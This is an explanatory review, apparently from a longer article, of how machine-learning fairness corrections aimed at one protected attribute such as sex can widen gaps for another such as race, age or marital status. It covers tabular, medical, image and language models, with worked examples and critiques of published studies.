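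minimize L(θ) subject to |(1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) d_θ(xᵢ)| ≤ c

Here L is the training loss, θ the model's parameters, zᵢ the protected attribute of person i, z̄ its average, d_θ(xᵢ) the signed distance and c the tolerance. The constraint uses covariance because a direct limit on approval rates makes the optimization much harder. It can also be added to the loss as a penalty. Training requires each person's sex, but the finished model makes decisions without it.

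For two groups, zero covariance means that the groups have the same average distance from the boundary. This does not guarantee equal approval rates, because a few high scores can raise a group's average enough to satisfy the constraint. For example, six of ten men might be at +1 and four at −1, while four of ten women are at +2 and six at −1. Both groups average 0.2, but the model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

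Whose predictions change depends on which changes reduce accuracy least. In the Adult dataset, the constraint reduced favorable predictions for men and increased them for women. Zafar and colleagues also used a bank's marketing data to compare clients aged 25 to 60 with younger and older clients. There, the constraint only reduced favorable predictions for the younger and older clients. That group had 1,978 people and the middle age range had 39,210, so lowering the small group's rate required far fewer changes than raising the large group's. Any selection effect on marital status would then depend on which of those 1,978 people lost favorable predictions. Zafar and colleagues also tried a version that protects the advantaged group's existing favorable predictions. It produced more favorable predictions for both groups, but was less accurate for the same degree of parity.

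The effect on untargeted attributes also depends on how flexible the model is. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, so changing the coefficient on income changes almost everyone's score. A flexible model, such as a neural network, can change the scores of people with one particular combination of features without changing other people's scores. In Zafar and colleagues' simulations, the fairness constraint rotated a linear model's decision boundary but greatly changed the shape of a more flexible model's boundary.

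The lender in the opening example spread its 50 extra approvals across married and single women, which shifted the marriage gap by only two points. A flexible model might instead give all 50 to women with joint bank accounts, all of them married. This would raise the approval rate by ten points for married applicants and leave it unchanged for single ones. Both solutions close the sex gap, and training favors whichever is more accurate. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* cites Cherepanova and colleagues, who attribute such trade-offs in deep learning to flexible decision boundaries.

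Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The first predicts the label, and the second predicts the protected attribute from the first model's output or its internal representation of a person. Training rewards the first model for accuracy and penalizes it when the second predicts correctly. If the protected attribute is sex, the first model's decisions end up revealing little about sex, but training does not penalize it for revealing marital status. It will rely less on a feature that helps predict both, such as a joint account, and may rely more on one that helps predict only marital status.

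Parity also forces errors when the groups have different shares of favorable labels. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the combined error of any method that learns fair representations in this case. A lending example shows why such a limit exists. If 80% of men and 60% of women would repay, and a lender approves the same share q of each, it must be wrong about at least |q − 0.8| of the men and |q − 0.6| of the women, so the two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points for any q. Parity on sex does not determine whether those errors fall on married or single people.

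Most of the change in favorable rates may occur in the advantaged group. *Software Fairness Dilemma* reports that, across 32 tasks with one protected attribute, adversarial debiasing lowered the advantaged group's favorable rate by an average of 2.6 percentage points and raised the disadvantaged group's by only 0.6. Fair-SMOTE also lowered the advantaged group's rate by 2.6 points but raised the disadvantaged group's by 4.9.

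### Why parity penalties lean toward the majority

A fairness penalty adds λ × ρ(Ŷ, A) to the training loss, where ρ measures the dependence between the decision and the protected attribute. A larger λ increases parity but usually reduces accuracy. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) showed that such training pulls every group toward the majority's outcomes.

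Suppose 80% of the lender's clients are men and repayment rates are the same as before. If the lender approves both groups at rate q, its total error is at least 0.8 × |q − 0.8| + 0.2 × |q − 0.6|. This minimum is 4% if q equals the men's repayment rate, 10% at the midpoint and 16% at the women's repayment rate. The most accurate choice is therefore to leave the men's approval rate at 80% and raise the women's to match.

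Lei and colleagues' theorem assumes that the features and the protected attribute fully determine the label, and that the majority group's share is ½ + δ. If the total violation of parity is at most ε, each group's rate of favorable decisions is within ε(1 + 1/(2δ)) of the majority's true rate of favorable labels. When the groups are almost equal in size, δ is close to zero and the bound is too loose to be useful.

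They tested the prediction on samples in which one group made up 80%. In Adult, with men as the majority, a penalty helped women by reducing the share of them predicted to have a low income from 92.3% to 77.3%, while the men's share rose only from 74.0% to 75.0%. In COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, white people were the minority and did worse. The share of them predicted not to reoffend fell from 74.7% to 49.0%, while the share for everyone else rose from 46.0% to 46.3%.

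Because the penalty changes the majority's decisions less, the majority's gap on a dependent second attribute tends to remain. By the formula in the previous section, the marriage gap after parity on sex is a weighted sum of the gaps among men and among women, and the larger group usually has more weight. If most clients are men and the penalty barely changes their decisions, most of the men's marriage gap will remain.

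The changes that do occur fall on the minority, where an overall check can miss them. Suppose women are 20% of clients, half of each sex is married, and women's approval rate rises by 15 points. If all the new approvals go to married women, their rate rises by 30 points and single women's does not change, but the gap between all married and all single clients shifts by only six points.

In one experiment, Lei and colleagues come close to directly testing the effect on a second attribute, the institution that holds a person's record. Four simulated institutions jointly trained a model on Adult without pooling their data. Women made up 80% of the records at the first institution and 20% at the other three. A parity penalty on sex reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 74.8% at the first institution, but only from 90.3% to 89.9% at the others. A parity model trained on the first institution's data alone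 reached 79.0%. The penalty therefore caused harmful spillover at the institution with the highest share of women, though in accuracy rather than approval rates.

### Changing decisions after training

The simplest correction to a finished model is a separate cutoff for each group. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) derives the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity. It approves people whose estimated chance of a favorable label reaches

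t(0) = 1 / [2 + λ / P(Y = 1, A = 0)] in group 0

t(1) = 1 / [2 − λ / P(Y = 1, A = 1)] in group 1

where λ is the number that equalizes the true-positive rates. If λ is zero, both cutoffs are 0.5. For a lender with 300 women and 400 men who would repay among 1,000 applicants, a λ of 0.12 would put the women's cutoff at 0.42 and the men's at 0.59. The only women affected are those who score between 0.42 and 0.5. If 20% of single women and 10% of married women are in that range, single women's approval rate rises by twice as much.

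*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds, along with a correction that achieves it for one specified protected attribute. The correction changes some of a model's decisions at random. A linear program, a standard optimization method, finds the probability of final approval for each combination of group and original decision. For example, a model might approve 80% of the men who would repay and 40% of those who would default, but 60% and 20% of the corresponding women. Rejecting one in six of the approved men and approving one in six of the rejected women brings the approval rates for both sexes to 66.7% among those who would repay and 33.3% among those who would default.

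The random draw depends only on sex and the original decision, so marital status does not affect it directly. If the model originally approved a share r of a group, the new share is 5r/6 if the group is all men and 1/6 + 5r/6 if it is all women. The approval gap between married and unmarried people of the same sex therefore shrinks by a sixth. This may be why, among the methods Chen and colleagues tested, the correction least often worsened fairness for untargeted attributes. The composition effect can still widen the overall marriage gap. Because the draw is random, two people with identical applications can also get different decisions.

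Reject option classification works in an uncertain band around the cutoff, such as scores from 0.4 to 0.6. With sex as the target, it approves every woman in the band and rejects every man. The table puts invented numbers on the case from the previous section in which this widens the racial gap, with 250 applicants in each cell:

| | Above the band | In the band, first approved | In the band, first rejected | Approved before | Approved after |
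|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 160 | 20 | 20 | 180 (72%) | 160 (64%) |
| Non-white men | 50 | 60 | 40 | 110 (44%) | 50 (20%) |
| White women | 50 | 40 | 50 | 90 (36%) | 140 (56%) |
| Non-white women | 40 | 10 | 20 | 50 (20%) | 70 (28%) |

The approval rate falls from 58% to 42% for men and rises from 28% to 42% for women, which closes the sex gap. But the rate rises from 54% to 60% for white applicants and falls from 32% to 24% for non-white applicants, so the racial gap widens from 22 points to 36. Sex and race are independent here, so the selection effect accounts for the entire 14-point increase.

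The harm depends on where the cutoff lies. This model scores white men highest and non-white women lowest. A very strict lender's cutoff would therefore fall among the white men's scores, and rejecting more white men would narrow the racial gap. A very lenient lender's cutoff would fall among the non-white women's scores, and approving more non-white women would also narrow the gap.

### Why leaving out protected attributes does not prevent spillover

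A lender that keeps sex, race and marital status out of its model's inputs can still cause these effects. As the first section explained, the composition effect does not depend on what information the model has. The selection effect requires only features that differ between married and single people of the same sex, such as household income. Zafar and colleagues' models made decisions without the protected attribute, and their constraint still moved men and women in opposite directions on the Adult dataset.

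Leaving out the targeted attribute can also change whom a correction disadvantages. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a "debiasing paradox" in which being a woman and caring for children are correlated and both can lower pay. Correcting for gender alone may disadvantage men who care for children or women who do not. A correction that uses gender directly might lower all men's scores, including those of fathers already penalized for caring for children. A correction that cannot use gender has to rely on related features, such as career breaks, so it would help those fathers but not women without children.

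The expected spillover in the table below comes on top of the composition effect.

| Intervention | People moved | Expected spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Broad groups, through the weight of their records | Usually small if the model follows the weighted labels |
| Disparate impact remover | People whose repaired features cross the cutoff | Preserves rank within each group, so an existing second gap can widen |
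| Fair-SMOTE | People who resemble the rarest combinations of group and label | Potentially large, in either direction |
| Covariance constraint | Whoever costs the least accuracy to move | Broad changes in a linear model; possibly large and concentrated in a flexible one |
| Adversarial debiasing | People whose features reveal the targeted attribute | Either direction; the model may rely more on features tied to the second attribute |
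| Demographic parity penalty | Mostly the smaller group | Leaves much of the majority's second gap and concentrates changes in the minority |
| Group-specific cutoffs | People between the old and new cutoffs | Favors whichever disadvantaged subgroup has more people just below the old cutoff |
| Randomized equalized odds | Random people with a given group and original decision | Narrows second gaps within each group |
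| Reject option classification | People in the uncertain band | Widens the second gap if people with one advantage and one disadvantage are near the cutoff; can narrow it otherwise |

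## Measured effects in credit, income, justice and health prediction

Chen and colleagues measured how often 11 interventions that target one protected attribute widen the gap for another. They used five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, the Taiwanese credit card data, and two from an American survey of medical spending, which are used to predict healthcare use. The protected attributes are sex and age in the credit card data, and sex and race in the others. Targeting each attribute in turn gives ten tasks.

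The researchers applied every method to four kinds of model: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network. They ran each setup 20 times, each time shuffling the records, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. They recorded the demographic parity gap, the equal opportunity gap and the average odds difference, which is the average of the signed gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, so opposite gaps can cancel. They then took the absolute value of each measure, so a gap counts the same whichever group is ahead.

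Ten tasks, four models and three measures give 120 scenarios per method. The untargeted gap, averaged over the 20 runs, grew in 57.5% of all scenarios, but that share varied greatly between methods.

Six of the methods appeared in the previous section. Of the other five, the prejudice remover penalizes dependence between predictions and the protected attribute during training, and the meta fair classifier adds a fairness constraint to training. Calibrated equalized odds adjusts calibrated scores to equalize an error rate across groups. MAAT combines a model trained for accuracy with one trained for fairness. FairMask replaces each person's recorded protected attribute with a value predicted from their other features.

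| Method | Untargeted gap grew | Grew with a "large effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Prejudice remover | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Disparate impact remover | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| FairMask | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Reweighing | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 37.5% | 4.2% |
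| MAAT | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Randomized equalized odds | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average | 57.5% | 29.1% |

The first five methods account for almost 90% of the large effects. The other six widened the untargeted gap in 40% of scenarios on average, but the effect was large in only 6%. The overall average therefore greatly understates how much a developer's choice of method matters.

### What counts as a large effect

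Chen and colleagues call an increase large if a Mann–Whitney U-test, which compares two sets of results by rank, gives a p-value below 0.05 and Cliff's δ is at least 0.428. Cliff's δ compares each of the 20 runs with the method to each of the 20 runs without it, which makes 400 pairs. It equals the share of pairs in which the gap is larger with the method, minus the share in which it is smaller. If there are no ties, a δ of 0.428 means that the gap is larger with the method in about 286 pairs and smaller in about 114.

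δ measures how consistently a gap grows, not by how many percentage points. Suppose a model's marriage gap varies between 4.0 and 4.2 points without an intervention and between 4.3 and 4.5 points with it. The gap is larger with the intervention in every pairwise comparison, so δ takes its maximum value of 1, although the gap has grown by only 0.3 points. The paper reports the size of the change in each scenario only in its data repository, so a lender cannot tell from the headline figures how much harm to expect.

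### How far 57.5% is from chance

An intervention that changed the untargeted gap in a random direction would widen it somewhat more than half the time, because the study uses absolute values. When two groups start with equal approval rates, any change in the gap widens it. If the starting gap were zero in 15% of scenarios and far from zero in the rest, random changes would widen it in 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 57.5% of scenarios, which is the reported average.

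The average is therefore poor evidence that interventions tend to harm other attributes. The results for individual methods are better evidence. Fair-SMOTE widened the untargeted gap in 106 of its 120 scenarios, while randomized equalized odds did so in only 27. The scenarios are not independent, since they reuse the same five files and the three measures are related, but both counts are far from 60, which is half the scenarios.

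The large effects also show that some methods do more than add noise. With 20 runs on each side, a method with no effect would produce a large increase in only about 1% of scenarios, but the five most harmful methods did so in 40% to 69%. However, the paper does not count large decreases, so adversarial debiasing, which widened the gap in 64% of scenarios, might have greatly narrowed it in many of the others.

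### Can such weak correlations explain the harm?

Chen and colleagues found less harm where the two protected attributes were more positively correlated. These are their results by dataset:

| Dataset | Correlation between attributes | Untargeted gap grew, sex targeted | Untargeted gap grew, race or age targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.101 | 44.7% | 56.8% |
| COMPAS | 0.068 | 40.9% | 33.3% |
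| Medical survey, first file | −0.015 | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| Medical survey, second file | −0.016 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Taiwanese credit | −0.069 | 84.1% | 76.5% |

The rank correlation of −0.640 across the ten tasks is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the tasks come from only five datasets. Averaging the two tasks from each dataset leaves five points with a rank correlation of −0.5. If the two quantities were unrelated, five points would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, 45% of the time.

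The spillover formula predicts that if interventions had only a composition effect, the untargeted gap would normally grow in almost none of the Adult and COMPAS scenarios, where the correlation is positive, and in almost all of the others. It grew in 44% of the scenarios with a positive correlation and 67% of those with a negative one. This difference is in the predicted direction but much too small for composition to be the main cause.

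The composition effect is probably small, which supports the same conclusion. In the Taiwanese file, men's default rate was 3.4 points higher than women's. If a model's predictions had the same gap, closing it would widen the age gap by about 0.2 points, assuming a correlation of −0.069 between sex and age and two age groups of equal size. Even if one age group had only 10% of the clients, the increase would be less than 0.4 points.

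A change of 0.2 points would also be hard to detect consistently. If a model predicts default for 12% of the 9,000 clients in each test set, the random split alone makes the gap between two age groups of equal size vary by more than half a point from run to run. An increase would have to be around half a point to count as a large effect.

Selection can easily produce changes of that size, because weak dependence does not reduce its effect. If an intervention raises the rate for older clients by two points more than for younger clients of the same sex, the age gap shifts by almost two points. Most of the larger changes in this study must have come from selection, at least for demographic parity.

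The case is less clear for the other two measures, which depend on correlations among people with the same true label. Chen and colleagues' table gives only the overall correlation for each dataset, so larger composition effects on these measures remain possible.

The study lists default as the favorable label in the Taiwanese file, so the equal opportunity gap compares how often the model identifies men and women who go on to default. A lender would usually want to compare how often the model approves men and women who would repay. The choice of label does not affect the size of the demographic parity gap. The study also does not test education or marital status in this file.

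*Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* proposes a way to disturb the data less than Fair-SMOTE does. Its method, Correlation Tuning, changes the recorded protected attribute of some people in the advantaged group who have the favorable label. It picks them at random until φ between the attribute and the label is zero. If n(a, y) is the number of records with attribute a and label y, the number to change is

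k = [n(1, 1) n(0, 0) − n(1, 0) n(0, 1)] / [n(0, 0) + n(1, 0)]

Among the past clients in the reweighing example, 400 of 500 men and 300 of 500 women repaid. The formula gives k = (80,000 − 30,000) / 300, or about 167. Relabeling 167 of the men who repaid as women brings the recorded repayment rate to 70% for both sexes. Nobody's marital status or repayment record changes, so the rates for married and single clients both stay at 70%. Reweighing the same records moved those rates to 72.7% for married clients and 67.4% for single clients. A model trained on the relabeled data can still have a composition effect.

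A second version of the method searches for the best value of φ instead of aiming for zero, because other features can still carry information about sex.

### Depression and other health predictions

In medicine, the favorable decision is often a correct warning, and a gap between groups means that a model misses more cases in one than in another. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) studied four populations: 911 American adolescents at varying risk of maltreatment, 4,184 French students, 36,259 participants in a US health survey, and 461,033 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The protected attributes varied by dataset and included sex, age, ethnicity, income and academic qualifications.

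The models were better at identifying depression in women than in men. The difference in true-positive rates was 41 percentage points among the American adolescents, 17 in the US survey and 11 in the UK Biobank. Most of the five corrections the researchers tested substantially reduced the gaps they targeted. In the US survey, for instance, reweighing reduced the gap between income groups from 25 points to 9.

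They found frequent harm for untargeted attributes but no uniform trend toward it. Deleting the targeted attribute from the data seemed most likely to widen other gaps. Calibrated equalized odds and the team's own method, Population Sensitivity-Guided Threshold Adjustment (PSTA), both of which change predictions after training, did better. PSTA gives a disadvantaged group a new cutoff so that its true-positive rate matches that of the whole population, while other groups keep the standard cutoff of 0.5.

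A plausible explanation for the harm from deletion is that a model without sex as an input relies more on income or education, both of which matter to other protected groups. The study does not test this directly.

Its analysis also suggests that improving fairness on one attribute can worsen it on another when the two are negatively correlated. Dang, Campello and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare*, examined this more closely with seven methods that change predictions after training. They used four medical datasets and four others, including Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data. Their odds measure takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel.

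With logistic regression, reject option classification widened the untargeted gap in true-positive rates in 11.1% of cases, the highest share of any method. By the odds measure, it did so in 36.1% of cases, again the highest, followed by PSTA with 18.1%. Its shares are much lower than the 85% that Chen and colleagues found for it, but the two studies differ in datasets, measures and how they group their results. The rankings are easier to compare, and in both studies reject option classification was among the most harmful methods and randomized equalized odds among the least. This agreement is only partial confirmation because both studies use Adult, COMPAS and the medical spending survey.

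PSTA looked safe in the 2024 study but was one of the three most harmful methods in the 2025 study. These results need not conflict, because the first study compared PSTA mostly with changes to the training data, while the second compared it only with other corrections made after training.

Randomized equalized odds, FACT and Multiaccuracy Boost generally narrowed untargeted gaps. FACT changes each group's balance of correct and incorrect decisions, while Multiaccuracy Boost repeatedly corrects a model's errors and does not need the protected attribute. However, all three methods reduced predictive performance, and FACT also widened the targeted gaps on average. A smaller untargeted gap may be a byproduct of lost accuracy, because a model that becomes worse at telling people apart will often treat their groups more alike.

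The evidence on correlation is suggestive but thin. For each method, Dang and colleagues compared the correlation between two protected attributes with how often the untargeted gap grew:

| Method | Correlation with frequency of harm | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PSTA | −0.708 | 0.007 |
| Reject option classification | −0.525 | 0.066 |
| GSTAR, which fits a separate cutoff for each group | −0.472 | 0.103 |

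The other four methods showed no significant relationship. Testing seven methods makes a false positive more likely, but the PSTA result just remains significant after a Bonferroni correction (0.0068 × 7 ≈ 0.048). The p-values are consistent with about 13 data points, so each estimate is imprecise.

Medical datasets had more negative correlations than the others and a higher share of cases with significant harm. This fits the composition effect, but the medical datasets also had more extreme imbalances in labels and group sizes. Those imbalances can affect how a correction selects people, so the comparison does not show that correlation caused the harm.

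In the heart disease dataset, the correlation between sex and age was 0.486, far stronger than any between protected attributes in Chen and colleagues' datasets. If the groups were equal in size, closing a ten-point sex gap would change the age gap by almost five points simply because the age groups contain different proportions of men and women. Dependence this strong can matter even if a method spreads its changes evenly.

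### Sex and race in COMPAS

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, looked for conflicts between fairness by sex and fairness by race in the COMPAS data. They applied 12 fairness methods to neural networks at varying strengths, for example by correcting only part of the training data. From the results they learned a causal graph, a diagram of which measurements affect which others, and used it to estimate each method's effect on each fairness measure. They counted a trade-off whenever a method improved one measure and worsened another.

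| Fairness measures compared | Trade-offs, sex targeted | Trade-offs, race targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of favorable rates, for both sex and race | 1 of 12 methods | 0 of 12 |
| Average odds difference, for both | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Ratio of favorable rates for sex, average odds difference for race | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Measured by favorable rates alone, fairness by sex and fairness by race almost never conflict in this file. They conflict more often when measured by average odds difference, especially when race is the target. The correlation between sex and race is the same whichever one a method targets, so it cannot by itself explain why the number of trade-offs rises from three when sex is the target to seven when race is. More likely, the methods change different people's decisions in the two cases.

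These counts overstate the harm to untargeted attributes because they include cases where the targeted measure got worse and the untargeted one improved. The study's explanations of the trade-offs are even less certain. The researchers learned six graphs, one for each attribute in three datasets, with an average of 138 arrows per graph, but only 14 arrows appeared in all six.

### Who gains and who loses

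A correction can narrow the gap between groups by helping one or hurting the other, and the gap alone does not show which happened. *Software Fairness Dilemma* measured the effect on each group separately in 44 tabular tasks, 32 of them with a single protected attribute. Testing eight methods on those 32 tasks gave 256 results. The favorable rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 64% of them and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%.

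The other 12 tasks had two protected attributes, which the methods handled together. The study ranked the four combined groups by how often each had the favorable label in the training data. Seven methods on 12 tasks gave 84 results:

| Combined group | Favorable rate rose significantly | Favorable rate fell significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Most favored | 15 | 41 |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
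| Least favored | 57 | 4 |

Favorable rates in the extreme groups mostly changed as intended. The middle groups usually contain people with one advantage and one disadvantage, such as white women and non-white men, and the effects on them depended more on the method. In the second group, for example, Fair-SMOTE raised the favorable rate in four tasks and lowered it in two, while MAAT raised it in three and lowered it in five. Because these methods were given both attributes, the results do not directly measure spillover, but they show that effects on people with mixed advantages are the hardest to predict.

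The paper's term for the pattern, "zero-sum," is accurate about its direction but not its size. One example is MirrorFair, which trains a second model on data with the protected attribute flipped and combines the two models' predictions. In the single-attribute tasks, it raised the overall favorable rate by 2.3 percentage points, so more people gained favorable decisions than lost them.

The researchers also tried applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group, which left every decision for the advantaged group unchanged. Accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the full method in 28 of the 32 tasks. The overall favorable rate rose by 3.3 points, compared with 2.3 under the full method, and a lender with a fixed budget may not be able to afford the extra approvals. The demographic parity gap was significantly larger than under the full method in 16 tasks and smaller in only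 one. Applying MirrorFair to only one group also does not avoid the composition effect.

Nizhnichenkov, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining knock-on effects of bias mitigation*, tried to identify the people whom bias corrections leave worse off. They tested seven corrections on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, a synthetic recruitment dataset and the Adult dataset. In every case they found people whose outcome had become unfavorable, and they attributed this change solely to the correction. On Adult, the affected share ranged from 6.4% to 16.9%.

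The study's method does not support that conclusion. It compares the corrected predictions with people's true labels, when it should compare them with the original model's predictions. A high earner whom both models predict to have a low income therefore counts as negatively affected by the correction, although their prediction has not changed. The original Adult model was wrong about 15.7% of people. The prejudice remover had the same accuracy, 84.3%, yet the study counts 10.3% of people as negatively affected by it. Some of them may have lost a favorable prediction, but the comparison cannot show how many.

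The paper's second step, which trains a decision tree to describe the affected people in simple rules, would still be useful with the right comparison. One rule from the Adult dataset describes unmarried people under 44 from Poland or France who work more than 43.5 hours a week and have capital gains below a set amount. A rule like this could alert a developer to harm by marital status or nationality when the correction targets another attribute. In these tests, though, the trees were unreliable. The study measured their precision for negatively affected people at no more than 34%, and often at zero.

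### The cost of correcting two attributes together

If correcting for one protected attribute can reduce fairness for another, one remedy is to correct for both at once. Chen and colleagues tested this with 11 methods, measuring the largest gap between any two combined groups, such as white men and non-white women. MAAT narrowed this gap in 98.3% of 60 scenarios, FairMask in 93.3% and reweighing in 90.0%. Randomized equalized odds, which does not need the training data, narrowed it in 85.0%.

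Two of the methods with the most harmful spillover also did badly when both fairness goals were part of the task. The meta fair classifier narrowed the combined gap in 28.3% of scenarios, and on average it widened the combined demographic parity gap by 19 percentage points. Reject option classification narrowed the combined gap in only 6.7% of scenarios. A conflict between the two goals therefore cannot fully explain these methods' poor results on untargeted attributes. Fair-SMOTE did better, narrowing the combined gap in 56.7% of scenarios. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* reports that Correlation Tuning reduced combined gaps by 50.3% for demographic parity, 42.1% for average odds and 29.5% for equal opportunity.

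Correcting for one protected attribute reduced accuracy by 2.1% on average, and correcting for two reduced it only slightly more, by 2.4%. But accuracy is a weak test when one label is much more common than the other. In the medical survey data, 83% of people have the unfavorable label, so a model that gives everyone that label is 83% accurate.

The F1-score is more sensitive to this problem. It combines precision, the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct, with recall, the share of people with that label whom the model identifies correctly. Chen and colleagues averaged the score over the two labels. It fell by 0.8% with one protected attribute and 1.7% with two, so they concluded that the loss doubles.

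Most of the increase comes from the prejudice remover, whose loss in F1-score grew from 3.4% to 10.4%. The average loss for the other ten methods grew only from about 0.6% to 0.9%. Among these, reweighing went from a loss of 0.3% to a gain of 0.2%, while MAAT's loss rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. A developer who picks a suitable method can therefore add a second protected attribute with only a modest loss in F1-score, at least on these five datasets.

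The study also compared each method with a crude baseline that improves parity by replacing a growing share of a model's predictions with the most common label. The methods balanced combined fairness and performance better than this baseline in 52.4% of cases on average, and made both worse in 18.4%. MAAT, FairMask and reweighing beat the baseline in 77% to 81% of cases.

Fairness corrections can also be made one attribute at a time, but the second correction can undo the first. *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) describes a sequential and a simultaneous method. The sequential method starts from the model with the best predictive performance and reduces the fairness gaps for one attribute at a time, with a penalty meant to preserve performance and earlier fairness gains. The simultaneous method balances performance and fairness for all the attributes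 in a single optimization.

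## Measured effects in image and language models

Image and language models usually have no column for sex or religion. They learn associations between such attributes from their training material, so dependence between attributes reflects that material as well as population shares. If most online photos of South Asian athletes show men, an image generator trained on them will tend to draw South Asian athletes as men. The model holds these associations in its internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers call representations entangled when the same numbers carry information about two attributes. Changing those numbers to correct one attribute also alters the other.

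### How removing one direction changes another

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called a hidden state, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. An attribute such as gender often corresponds roughly to a direction in this space. Researchers can estimate the direction by comparing hidden states for matched inputs, such as "He is" and "She is". A hidden state's projection, or reading, for that attribute is how far it lies along the direction.

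Let g and r be directions of length 1 for gender and religion, and let h be a hidden state. The overlap between the directions is c = g · r, the cosine of the angle between them. A common way to remove gender is to subtract the part of h that lies along g:

h′ = h − (h · g) g

The new religion reading is therefore

h′ · r = h · r − c (h · g)

The change is minus the overlap times the gender reading that was there before. This has the same form as the composition effect, −d × G_A, with the overlap between directions in place of the difference in group shares. For example, if g = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6:

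| Hidden state | Gender reading before | Religion reading before | Religion reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| (2, −1.5) | 2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Removing gender shrinks the religion reading in the first row, creates one in the second, and reverses and doubles it in the third.

If the gender and religion directions are at right angles, a change along the gender direction leaves the religion reading the same. The model's output on religious topics can still change, because later layers combine the readings in nonlinear ways, and the effect of the religion reading may depend on the gender reading.

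### Chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, gave an early example of spillover in image models. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays, using a collection of 223,413 images. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it. With ordinary training, the gap in AUC between men and women averaged 0.047 on the test images. They then added a penalty for any difference between the two sexes' training losses:

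minimize L + α |L_men − L_women|

The average gap fell to 0.028, and AUC rose for both sexes. The largest improvement was for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Its sex gap fell from 0.088 to 0.016, but the differences between age groups grew.

The evidence for this harm is limited. The paper shows the age results only for consolidation, and the test set has just 234 images. Each age group contains few X-rays with consolidation, so some of the widening may be due to chance. The penalty also didn't consistently reduce the sex gap it targeted, which rose from 0.030 to 0.059 for another condition, pleural effusion.

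However, the proposed mechanism is plausible. X-rays of people of similar age tend to lie close together in the network's internal space. When training adjusts the decision boundary to equalize results between the sexes, it can change the predictions for a whole cluster of similar images, which would be a selection effect.

The same team tested face recognition on photos of celebrities. Their standard model recognized 94.9% of men's photos and 90.7% of women's. To improve accuracy for women, they trained a version that had to separate different women's faces by a wider margin. This cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4 on new photos of people in the training data, but the gap grew from 4.2 points to 8.1 for people outside the training data.

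The researchers checked skin tone by hand in the photos where the sex gap had narrowed. Dark-skinned people made up 6.3% of the photos that went from correct to incorrect, but only 3.8% of those that went from incorrect to correct. The difference is statistically significant, but it does not prove that accuracy fell overall for dark-skinned people. Women's accuracy rose by 3.4 points on these photos while men's fell by 1.5, so more photos probably became correct than incorrect, and 3.8% of the larger group could include more dark-skinned people than 6.3% of the smaller one.

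The results are clearer on a second set of photos, labeled by race. The wider margins lowered accuracy by 2.6 points for Indian faces and by 4.0 to 4.6 points for African, Asian and Caucasian faces. The gap between the best and worst groups grew from 4.5 points to 6.5. The sex gap had also widened for unfamiliar people, so the loss of fairness by race did not come with a gain in fairness by sex.

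A cruder intervention aimed at sex had the opposite effect on race. The researchers randomly swapped the identity labels on some of the men's training photos. With 30% of the labels swapped, the sex gap among unfamiliar people fell from 4.6 points to 3, and women's accuracy rose slightly, although one would expect the swaps only to make the model worse for men. On the race-labeled photos, a model trained with swapped labels improved most for Asian faces, the group with the lowest accuracy, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 4.5 points to 3.3.

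### Age and lesion site in skin diagnosis

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Muffin*, studied models that classify photos of skin lesions into eight diseases. They compared accuracy by the patient's age, sex and lesion site, the part of the body where the lesion is. Lesion site is not a protected attribute in the usual sense, but a model that works poorly on some parts of the body can still fail the patients concerned. For each attribute, the researchers added up how far each group's accuracy was from overall accuracy:

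U = Σ_g |accuracy of group g − overall accuracy|

A score of zero means every group has the same accuracy. Scores for sex were below 0.12 in every model, while scores for age and site were often above 0.4. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups reached 36 percentage points for age and 45 for site.

The team tried two standard remedies, rebalancing the training data and adding a fairness term to the loss. They aimed each remedy at age or site and found that improving one tended to worsen the other. In their main example, which used the small model, age improved by 21.05% (from 0.38 to 0.30) and site worsened by 1.85% (from 0.54 to 0.55). The gain on age was large and the effect on site was tiny, since an increase of 0.01 spread over nine body sites is about a tenth of a percentage point per site.

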